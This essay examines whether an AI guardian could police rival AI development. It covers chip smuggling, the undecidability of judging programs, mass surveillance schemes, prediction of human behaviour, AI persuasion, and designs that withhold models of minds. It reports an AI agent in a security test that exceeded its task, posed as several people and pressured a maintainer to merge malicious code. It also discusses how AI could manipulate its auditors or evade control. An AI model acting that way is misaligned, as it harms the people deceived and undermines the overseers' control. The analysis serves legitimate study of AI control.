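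This kind of evidence may not last. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement comes into force. A secret project would then need computers but hardly any scientists, so the disappearance of well-known researchers would no longer reveal it. It would still need people to install the cooling, at least until robots could do that. As AI takes over the research, a guardian would rely less on its knowledge of scientists and more on its ability to find chips.

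Governments also have to keep wanting the inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development and pay to monitor each other. Cooperation is possible while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project could match the most advanced existing AI sooner, leaving the other country less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement can last 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Both figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they are far shorter than the Nanny's 200-year term. A guardian that relied on governments for access would have to notice when one of them no longer found the arrangement worthwhile, which foreign ministries already try to do, with mixed results.

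### What the smugglers got past

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but people have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate's 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

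Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. The first was to add up the cases in indictments and press reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjust for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000. The second was to multiply the number of dealers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. It is reassuring that the two estimates roughly agree, but the first depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of the smuggling has been detected, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 660,000, the smuggled chips would fill 66 sites of 10,000 chips each, a size that satellites can usually spot, or supply more than 80,000 groups of researchers with eight chips each.

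In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro, which is not itself a defendant. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers while pretending to be their final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in 2025. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy auditors. Before a government inspection, a security camera recorded two people using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial numbers and move them to the dummies. A broker has pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, and Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not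 guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

If the allegations are true, the smugglers succeeded for a while because they knew what the inspectors would count. A better physical test would have exposed them, since a dummy can't run a computation, and so would some knowledge of business. Epoch AI quotes the prosecutors' claim that the front company had no capacity to store or use the quantities it was buying. Anyone who knew what a firm of that size normally needs could have asked questions before visiting the warehouse.

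A guardian with access to every camera would have had the footage too, but two people with a hair dryer and some cardboard boxes aren't doing anything obviously wrong. To recognize the fraud, the guardian would have to know that labels identify servers, that an inspector is due, and that he will trust the labels. By the age of five, most children can make this kind of simple prediction about what another person will believe.

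Searchers can sometimes use records instead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Finding this gap takes only subtraction, but interpreting it takes more care because two countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third country.

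The guardian would also have to know which governments would help. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, and American reporters found dozens of dealers offering them. In April 2025 the US tightened its rules on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions. Over the next few months, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch AI cites. An economist could have predicted that a stricter ban would make smuggling more profitable. Even a willing government depends on companies for evidence. In November 2026 Singapore complained that Super Micro had given its investigators only limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

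A guardian with authority everywhere would have an easier job than American customs officers, who have no power beyond the border, where the trade is legal. But the smugglers wanted money, and they could sell the chips fairly openly once the chips were in China. A group secretly building a rival to the guardian would have to keep its chips hidden, and would presumably try harder to do so.

### Can the guardian judge a program?

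Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it would harm people. A guardian that finds a rival's program before anyone has run it might therefore be unable to tell from the code whether that program is harmful.

The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would stop and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

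Now suppose there is an algorithm, Harm, that always determines correctly whether a program will harm people. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and write a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*, with no connection to the outside world.
2. Harm people.

HaltHarm gets to the second step, where it harms people, if and only if *T* stops on input *I*. Anyone could therefore find out whether *T* stops by building HaltHarm and applying Harm to it. Since this would work for every *T* and *I*, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

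The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is or whom it affects. All the difficulty is in the first step, which has nothing to do with people, so a perfect understanding of human society wouldn't help. Greater intelligence wouldn't help either, as long as the guardian is itself running an algorithm. The result limits what a guardian can do, but it doesn't support the claim that a guardian must understand people.

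The limit is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it rules out only a method that works for every program. Many particular programs are easy to judge. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove useful facts about restricted kinds of software, such as train-scheduling systems, and that approximate methods could have a low error rate. They doubt that methods for restricted software could ever cover a superintelligence, which would need to be able to run any program and take the state of the whole world as input.

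They use busy beavers, simple abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop, to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. When they wrote, nobody had settled the case of machines with five internal states, because about 40 of them behaved so irregularly that nobody had proved they never stop. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled it in 2024. The general problem is undecidable, but people solved the five-state case with enough work on individual machines. A guardian could study a rival's program in the same way, though the program would be enormously larger and might be running elsewhere while the guardian studied it.

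### Banning whatever fails the test

A simpler option is for the guardian to forbid any program it can't verify. It could search for a proof that the program is safe for a fixed time, and ban the program if it didn't find one. This procedure always gives an answer. If the proofs are sound, it never approves a program that violates the guardian's definition of safety, though it bans many harmless ones. The theorem doesn't rule out this procedure, because it only rules out a test that is right about every program.

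Current proposals for AI agreements also lean towards blocking AI activity unless it has been verified or approved. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors switch off hardware if they can't verify what it is doing. Scher points out that it is hard to show that a model couldn't do forbidden research, which favours letting chips run only approved models rather than banning models one at a time.

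Defining safety requires the knowledge of people that the proof itself did not. A proof that a program will never launch a missile does not show that it will never persuade somebody else to launch one. To cover persuasion, the guardian would need a definition that separates manipulation from honest argument, and a way to predict which one a listener is getting. It might do better to ban persuasive programs altogether and accept the loss of some harmless ones.

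Alfonseca and colleagues note that the world already runs billions of programs without any formal guarantee that they are safe. A guardian that banned all of them would immediately shut down hospitals and power stations, so it would need a rule for which programs have to pass its safety test. Testing only programs that run on large computers would be an easy rule to apply, but it would miss a capable program that runs on a small one.

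It isn't clear that any advanced AI system would pass a safety test for an approved list. Scher reports that all current methods for finding models safe enough to include face significant challenges. Nobody can currently set a reliable upper limit on what a model can do, and some models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If the guardian were a large neural network, it would probably fail its own test. Its builders would have to exempt it on weaker evidence, and other governments would ask why their own systems didn't deserve the same exemption.

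### A rival that works through people

An AI system that is already running can try to get people to act for it. The *Incident Report* published in August 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test in which this happened. AISI had set AI agents a computer security challenge 122 times, using seven different models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

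In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions had caused real harm, but it thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agent believed the people it was writing to were real. The incident is good evidence that current systems can attempt this kind of deception without being told to, but weak evidence of how often they would do it elsewhere.

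A guardian with no grasp of human motives could have caught this agent. AISI's security team became suspicious because of unusual data transfers, before anyone knew what the agent was saying to whom. The code was malicious no matter who had recommended it. A guardian could find out that several apparent strangers were one program by tracing their accounts. It could also forbid AI systems from posing as people.

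A guardian AI would have much more trouble if a rival AI recruited real people. Suppose the rival convinces an accountant that it is her company's auditor and asks her to make a confidential payment to a computer chip supplier. She uses her own account, has the authority to pay, and believes she is doing her job. A guardian that only watches what people do would see a routine payment. The guardian could check the supplier and follow the chips, but to recognise the manipulation itself, it would have to know what the accountant believes and that her belief is false.

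Statistics may not fill the gap. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a security engineer describes years of trying to flag unusual computer behaviour automatically and says "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. The same work describes one practitioner's preferred way of finding rogue agents, which is to monitor traffic to companies that run AI models. This would catch a rival that rents its computing power but not one with its own chips. A guardian could learn a long list of known frauds without understanding why any of them works. It would then recognise the false auditor if somebody had already described that trick, but would probably miss a new one.

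To anticipate new tricks, the guardian has to understand what would persuade people, and how well depends on the rival. A good fraud investigator's understanding, applied to many more cases, would be enough against a rival with the skill of an ordinary swindler. If the rival understood people better than any human does, the guardian might need superhuman understanding too, unless it could stop the rival by taking away its computers. Because a superhuman manipulator could defeat any number of competent detectives, rival AIs support the argument from policing in a way that human offenders did not.

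Knowledge of people could also mislead the guardian about the rival's motives. AISI concluded that its agent had deceived people to complete the task. An investigator looking for greed or a grudge would have found neither, and would have learned more from the agent's instructions and the point where it got stuck. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. To follow such cooperation, a guardian would need to know how AI agents find and use each other's work, which experience with human conspirators would not teach it.

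### The supervisor and the chimpanzees

Goertzel used his chimpanzee comparison to answer critics who feared that the Nanny would fail to spot a technology more intelligent than itself. He seems to have meant that a clever supervisor needs no theory of chimpanzee society. If she sees a chimp dragging a crate towards a high window, she can tell that it is going to climb out, possibly before the chimp has formed the plan. If the Nanny were as far ahead of human inventors as she is of the chimp, it could see what they were building without understanding their motives.

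Real zookeepers have a mixed record of containing animals. In 2019, chimpanzees at Belfast Zoo propped a large branch against the wall of their enclosure and climbed out. The keepers were much cleverer than the chimpanzees and would have understood the branch's purpose, but to prevent the escape they also had to notice it in time.

The larger problem with the comparison is that chimpanzees can't build another supervisor, and the critics were asking about people who build something at least as intelligent as the Nanny. Goertzel came close to admitting this when he answered a different objection, based on Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. He replied that the argument applies to systems competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have none unless somebody "managed to sneak past its defenses" and created an equally capable AI. The Nanny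 has to prevent exactly that, so an explanation of how it would succeed can't assume its superiority.

People evading the Nanny would also have help from AI. An inventor with a good AI assistant can design things she couldn't have designed alone, and hide them better. She can switch to a better assistant whenever somebody releases one, while the Nanny's intelligence stays nearly fixed. Chalmers worried that a rival would overtake the Nanny before its builders had finished it, but this could also happen slowly afterwards.

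Goertzel could reply that the Nanny would ban such assistants well before they could rival it. That would keep people relatively weak, but they would then have to work out how to create a better kind of AI without the most useful research tools. Before its term ends, the Nanny must also let a laboratory build the more intelligent AI that will replace it. That laboratory will have the same chips and power supply as one building a rival, and much the same code, so the Nanny will have to determine which of them is building its replacement.

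## Ways a guardian could do with less understanding

Most of a guardian's tasks seem to need a competent person's understanding of other people, applied far more widely than any police force could manage. Superhuman understanding seemed necessary mainly against a rival that manipulates people better than any human can. A designer who wants to limit how much the guardian models people could therefore build many copies of a system with ordinary judgement, have machines watch and people interpret what the machines record, or forbid the machine to model minds at all.

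### A watcher for every person

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, asks whether an institution run by AI could hold on to power for millions of years. The institution it imagines already dominates the world's armies and economy and can produce any number of loyal AI systems, each about as capable as a person. It could police the world by sheer numbers, assigning one of these systems to watch each human being all the time. This would work at least as well as having a loyal human follow each person around, and Forethought considers it much more extreme than necessary. Forethought doesn't think the argument needs superintelligence.

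By watching people constantly, a guardian would also get to know them in some depth. A detective usually meets a suspect after the crime and has a few weeks to get to know him. A guardian that had watched a biologist for ten years would know how she talks when she is nervous, which colleague she trusts, and that she never stays late on a Friday. It could notice a change in her behavior without any special insight, much as people notice when a husband or wife is hiding something.

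Using AI to watch everyone would be expensive at 2022 computing prices. Renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which Forethought thinks probably supply at least as much computing power as a human brain uses, cost $10 an hour. At that rate, watching one person all year would cost $87,600, and watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and Forethought expects human-level AI to make the world much richer. It concludes that the watchers would eventually take up only a small share of what the economy could produce.

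They would make mistakes, but Forethought expects the institution to survive these mistakes because a serious attempt to overthrow it would probably take many steps that look dangerous. If a watcher notices each step half the time, and its misses are independent, a ten-step plot has about one chance in a thousand of going unnoticed. A guardian against plagues has less room for error, because somebody with the right training might need only two suspicious steps to cause one, and would escape the same watcher one time in four. Reducing that chance to one in a million would require a watcher that misses only one step in a thousand.

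Adding watchers helps if they make different mistakes. Forethought suggests protecting against random drift in AI systems' values by having many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question separately, then following the majority. A guardian could judge suspects the same way. If each judge is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a panel of 11 reaches the wrong verdict about 3 times in 10,000. But copies of one model probably share many of their errors, while human police officers are fooled by different things. If a forged invoice fools one copy, a thousand more may accept it too, and an offender who finds a trick that works on his own watcher can sell it to everybody else.

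Having many watchers helps less when they are watching something more capable than themselves. Forethought concedes that an AI may not understand the purpose or consequences of what a much more capable AI is doing, so the institution might have to ban every system more capable than its own. Many watchers of ordinary ability could be enough to police people, but only while the guardian keeps people from getting better AI.

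### Predicting groups

AI systems already predict some kinds of human behaviour about as well as experts do. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects, such as how much a message changes people's answers. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

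Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked newer models to predict the results of economic studies from the studies' plans. The results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. One asked how much a change to an online shop's terms would alter the share of visitors who bought something. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Always guessing the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082.

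On the 862 questions that were recent enough to test Astra, its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that average and 0.030 for GPT-5.1. Four models released between GPT-5.1 and Astra all scored between 0.022 and 0.024, so the latest gains are small. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time, and for five of the six models, they contained it between 75 and 83 percent of the time. A guardian could use such ranges to decide which cases to refer to people. Vivalt warns that studies with detailed public plans may be unusually easy to forecast.

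With enough data, a fairly small model can do well at predicting how people will answer in social science experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies that weren't in its training data, its predictions matched the spread of people's answers 26 percent better than before the training, and 13 percent better than GPT-4o's did.

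Binz and colleagues claimed in 2025 that AI can predict behaviour in any experiment that words can describe. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that critics have attacked the methods behind this claim. It also reports that AI predictions of economic field experiments can fail, particularly where gender, ethnicity or social norms matter. Such failures would be a problem for a guardian, because it would have to work in every society.

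Most of these figures describe averages over many people, whose individual quirks largely cancel out, but a guardian often wants to know what one person will do. Suppose half the participants in an experiment read a leaflet that raises their scores by 0.1 standard deviations. A forecaster who knew that effect exactly could explain only about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in scores between participants, because nearly all of it comes from differences unrelated to the leaflet.

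### Predicting one person's life

Sociologists tested individual prediction in the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the data came from a 15-year study that interviewed more than 4,200 families six times. Contestants tried to predict up to six outcomes for 15-year-olds, including their grades, their perseverance, and hardship (whether their household had gone short of necessities). A score of 1 meant perfect accuracy, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average every time. The best entries scored 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs.

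*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) extended the approach to hundreds of life outcomes, and the predictions were still poor, which suggests that the earlier outcomes were not unusually hard to predict.

Another possibility is that 4,200 families were too few. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) reports a challenge in which teams trained models on the official records of 4 million people and predicted births among another million. The best model, a combination of decision trees, had an F1 score of 0.59, three times that of a simple demographic baseline. A model scores 0.59 if, for example, 59 percent of the people it flags have a child and it flags 59 percent of the people who do. A transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) trained on whole life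 histories scored 0.57, as did a language model trained for the task.

This would be a very poor test for finding rare offenders. If one person in six has a child during the period and both shares are 59 percent, the model wrongly flags 8.2 percent of the people who don't. A guardian using an equally accurate test to look for 8,000 violators among 8 billion people would flag 4,720 of them, along with about 656 million innocent people.

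In a separate part of the challenge, which used survey answers, two models performed substantially worse when the researchers retrained them without people's answers about their plans to have children. Surveys are unlikely to provide similar information about crimes, because people who are planning one tend not to disclose it.

These results don't show what a superhuman intelligence could do with the same records. The predictions may be poor because the records leave out something important, or because much of life depends on chance. Insight into a father's character, for example, wouldn't reveal that his employer is about to go bankrupt. In either case, fresh information looks more useful to a guardian than a deeper theory of human nature. A guardian needs to know who is assembling a weapon this week, which it may be able to find out by watching, and it seldom needs to know what a child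 will be doing in ten years.

### Persuasion by volume

AI already persuades people better than human experts do, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes.

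The AI systems changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, and by 5.6 points more than the top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but these debaters still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

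Slowing the AI down did close the gap. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each one, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. When it had to write messages of human length at human speed, it did as well as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of such claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in average persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

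The AI therefore seems to have been superhuman in how much it said, and its understanding of the audience may have been no better than a champion debater's. The participants were talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI might not do as well against someone the audience already knows and trusts.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. This effect had disappeared when the researchers offered participants a new bonus in September 2026, about four and a half months later. The changes of opinion mostly faded too. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a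 statistically undetectable 0.4. A guardian could talk to people every day, but the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

### Machines that watch and people who interpret

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) leaves much of the interpreting to people. Bostrom, a philosopher, considers the possibility that somebody will invent a technology that lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction cheaply. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" that could stop them, which would work as follows:

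1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones.
2. The tag sends encrypted pictures and sound to computers, which classify what the wearer is doing and what objects are nearby.
3. If the software finds something suspicious, it passes the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" looks and listens.
4. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, and send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

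The software would blur intimate parts of the body and could hide people's identities until an investigation needed them. Machines and other people would watch the officers. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder of what else such a system could do.

He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. At the rates Forethought cites, the computing for a full-time human-level watcher would become that cheap sometime between 2033 and 2058. Until then, an affordable filter may have to be much simpler than a human mind.

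A simple filter would also need many officers. If the software referred each person to an officer once a year, and each case took ten minutes, the world would need about 740,000 officers working 1,800 hours a year. Daily referrals would require 270 million officers. Paying each of them $10,000 a year would cost about $340 per person watched, more than twice the whole budget.

With this division of labour, the machine needs to understand little about people. The software has to recognise a fermenter, a rifle or hands mixing powders, and the officer can ask what they are for. But nobody reviews what the software doesn't flag. If it catches 99 percent of 8,000 violators, even perceptive officers never hear about the other 80. Those it misses may be the most careful violators, or people using a method that nobody has described to it. Cameras around people's necks would also reveal little about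 a fraud conducted in ordinary business letters, or about what a program was doing on a rented computer.

The officers can make mistakes too. Robodebt went on for years even though the people running it had access to warnings about its method. A human reviewer therefore protects the innocent only if she has the time and authority to stop a case. Reviewers can also be persuaded, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it. Officers who watch the raw footage would be harder to mislead than officers who read the software's summary, but they would review fewer cases.

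Bostrom recognised that the system could help a tyrant as easily as a benign government. He also argued that a vulnerable world might need effective global governance, because policing within countries does not restrain a government that wants to use the technology itself.

### A machine that may not model minds

Yudkowsky considered a more drastic restriction. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a page on a website he helped create to explain difficult ideas, describes an AI that may model minds only in approved, limited ways. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out particular orders, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. The genie could still be extremely good with physical things. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that it might invent and deploy nanotechnology.

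The restriction would make it harder for the AI to deceive or manipulate its programmers, improve itself rapidly, or reason about what a hostile superintelligence might do. It would also address mindcrime, the danger that a very detailed simulation of a person might be conscious and suffer.

Arbital describes two kinds of design. In one, the AI has a clean internal structure and may be able to modify itself. It detects when a problem is about to become a problem about minds, and handles it with a set of permitted models. In the other, the AI doesn't improve itself and runs on algorithms its programmers know. The programmers give it little ability to model people.

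The self-modifying design needs a reliable way to tell when the AI is modelling a human, including when it is modelling something that people partly affect. That covers almost everything a guardian looks at. The price of fertiliser depends on what farmers expect, and the position of a parked van depends on what the driver intended. With the known algorithm, human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI studied it, but Arbital points out that this would take a lot of vigilance if the AI requested a new human-modelling topic every second. At five minutes per request, handling them around the clock would take 900 people, each working eight hours a day.

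The genie also gives up some of the most obvious ways to learn what its makers mean. If somebody orders it to shut down a factory, it can work out which valves to close but may not realise that the owners would mind if it flooded the building. Its makers would still have to solve most of the problem of building a powerful AI that accepts correction.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Arbital that the idea wasn't worth much thought yet because it was so unlikely to matter. He would be shocked if people accepted such a massive loss of effectiveness for safety. He thought they might if all the reasonable ways of controlling AI had failed, and if either the world became very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group took over the world. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is under control only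 until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

His objection about effectiveness is weaker against a limited guardian than against a commercial product, because a world that agreed to install a guardian would already be unusually well coordinated. The objection would regain its force if somebody built a rival without the same handicap. His objection about control applies fully, because it would be reckless to give robots and weapons to a machine that behaves well only while it doesn't think about its operators.

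### Auditors the machine has not studied

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, make a broader case for machines that don't model people. They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city, with plans that look good to the people reviewing them. If the AI knows only about transport, their approval is fairly strong evidence that the plans are good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the plans may look good because it has learned what convinces the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

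The same thing could happen when people check a guardian's accusations. Suppose half of its accusations are sound, and human reviewers accept 90 percent of the sound ones and 10 percent of the unsound ones. Then 90 percent of the accusations they accept are sound. If the guardian learns what convinces the reviewers, and they start to accept 80 percent of the unsound ones, that share drops to 53 percent, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

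Leaving out the human model doesn't remove this problem entirely. If the builders keep rejecting versions of the machine that produce bad-looking plans, they will gradually end up with versions whose plans look good. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when people reject a version, not every time the machine looks for a plan.

They also worry about bugs. If a programming error makes a machine pursue the opposite of its intended goal, the result is much worse when the goal is about human preferences than when it is about solving puzzles. They think a small design change would be enough to turn a machine that accurately models people into one that manipulates them. And if a machine accurately represents and cares about what people value, someone who wants to control it can threaten those things.

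Kumar and Garrabrant list several difficulties with their own proposal. It isn't clear how a machine that is brilliant at proving theorems could be used to make anyone's future better. Many tasks contain hidden information about people, since a transit system is for passengers and even a puzzle reflects the interests of whoever set it. People who try to write down exactly what they want usually leave something out, and a machine that knows nothing about people can't fill in the gap. Imitating human thought may also be the best way to get good performance. Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive.

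Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted much of this reasoning but thought it better to find ways to cope with human models. He pictured an AI's makers selecting the behaviour they want from a huge set of things it could do. Each bit of information halves the set, so ten bits would be enough to pick one behaviour out of 1,024, but real tasks need far more. The most useful AI will be the one that obtains and correctly interprets the most information about what people want. An AI with that much information understands people very well, and limiting the information also limits how useful the AI can be.

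Shah thought such limits would matter only if nobody built the more useful kind of system first. That would require strong global coordination, or a single project with a sudden large lead. In a later conversation with Garrabrant, he agreed it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, where understanding people is much of the job. He gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of an AI that can do scientific work without modelling people. Garrabrant thought even a physics system might learn a good deal about people if they supervised its reasoning as well as its answers.

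The large language models of 2026 have learned mostly from human writing, so they already contain a model of humans that their makers would have to remove. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in computer-generated virtual worlds, where it would be less likely to learn about people. But a guardian trained this way would lack most of what human writing could have taught it about laboratories, weapons and the law.

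### Which tasks survive each restriction

Some policing work is close to physics and some is close to marketing, so a guardian under each restriction could do some jobs but not others. The table assumes that the many copies have ordinary human judgement and that the software in the second arrangement recognises only objects and movements.

| Task | Many human-level copies | Software filters, people interpret | No models of minds |
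|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing physical thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patrolling a fixed list of targets | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a robust plan |
| Judging what a laboratory is for | Yes, unless one trick fools every copy | Yes, if the filter flags it | Only from physical evidence |
| Anticipating new attacks | As well as good human experts | As well as good human experts, but the filter needs updating | Technical attacks, but not frauds or coups |
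| Keeping people's cooperation | Yes, if people accept the watching | Partly, through the officers | People would have to do it |
| Stopping an AI that recruits people | If it manipulates no better than a good swindler | If the officers see the messages in time | Only by tracing accounts, money and chips |

A guardian with no model of minds could still do much to enforce a ban on large AI clusters or nuclear material. A ban on biological weapons would also need human inspectors to judge people's purposes, and as the technology gets cheaper, they would have more cases to judge and less time for each.

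### The model that catches a deceiver can deceive

Any guardian that judges people's beliefs for itself has a model it could also use to manipulate them. To recognise that a rival AI has tricked the accountant into paying for its chips, the guardian needs something like a function *f*(*m*), the probability that she will make the payment after receiving message *m*. It can then compare the value of *f* for the message she received with the value for an honest version that says who wants the money and why. If she is very likely to pay after the false message but very unlikely to pay after the honest one, the guardian has good evidence of manipulation.

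To manipulate her itself, the guardian would compute *f*(*m*) for thousands of possible messages and send the one with the highest value. Both jobs use the same function, so a more accurate one makes the guardian better at both.

The builders could keep *f* in a separate system that answers questions only about messages somebody has already sent. A limit on queries would also make manipulation harder, because detection takes a few queries per message while a search for the most persuasive message takes thousands. But the guardian also has legitimate reasons to ask about messages it hasn't sent. Before it warns a city about a nerve gas leak, it should find the wording least likely to cause a stampede, and comparing even three drafts is a small search.

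Hackenburg's results suggest restricting the guardian more directly, by making it write short messages at human speed. This would remove the advantage the AI had in those experiments, but the guardian would still be as persuasive as a well-prepared debating champion and could talk to everyone at once.

Withholding a detailed model of humans might not prevent persuasion either. The AI's advantage in the experiments came largely from the number of claims it made, and a machine that understood only chemistry could still overwhelm a safety committee with claims about chemistry. The experiments can't show how well that would work, because every system tested had learned from human writing. A guardian without that model would probably be worse at choosing its claims, but it would also be worse at noticing when someone else was deceiving the committee. If its makers want it to notice deception,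 they have to give it the model and rely on its goals to keep it from using the model against them.

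## Why knowing human values does not make a system care about them

A guardian that can tell when somebody is deceiving a committee also knows a good deal about the people who built it. If they ordered it to prevent deaths from engineered plagues, and it considered sealing every family in its home permanently, it would know without being told that nobody had meant that. Optimists infer that it would drop the plan. If they are right, a deep understanding of people makes a guardian safer, and its makers can worry less about how they word its rules.

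### The nanny that should have known better

Loosemore (2014) combatively defended this hope in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, which attacks a common kind of story about AI. In the version his title refers to, by the psychologist Gary Marcus, somebody programs an all-powerful computer to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore thought the story contradicted itself, because the computer has to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet also has to believe that kindness might mean doing something violent to people against their will.

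Loosemore argued that such a machine would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. Concepts like happiness are vague, its probability estimates contain errors, and since it can't search forever, its conclusions may depend on where it stopped. When its programmers tell it that the drip is such a mistake, it has overwhelming evidence that they are right. The scenario requires the machine to go ahead anyway. He called the assumption behind this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and he thought no coherent system could act on that assumption while knowing how fallible its own reasoning was.

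Loosemore blamed the doctrine on picturing AI as a machine that reasons with explicit statements and maximises a number. He preferred what he called swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. In such a system, the order to maximise pleasure would be one constraint among thousands, and people's screams would supply many of the others. He knew of no working general intelligence of the first kind, and counted the world's roughly seven billion people as examples of the second. Large neural networks also look more like the second kind, because they draw on a lot of context.

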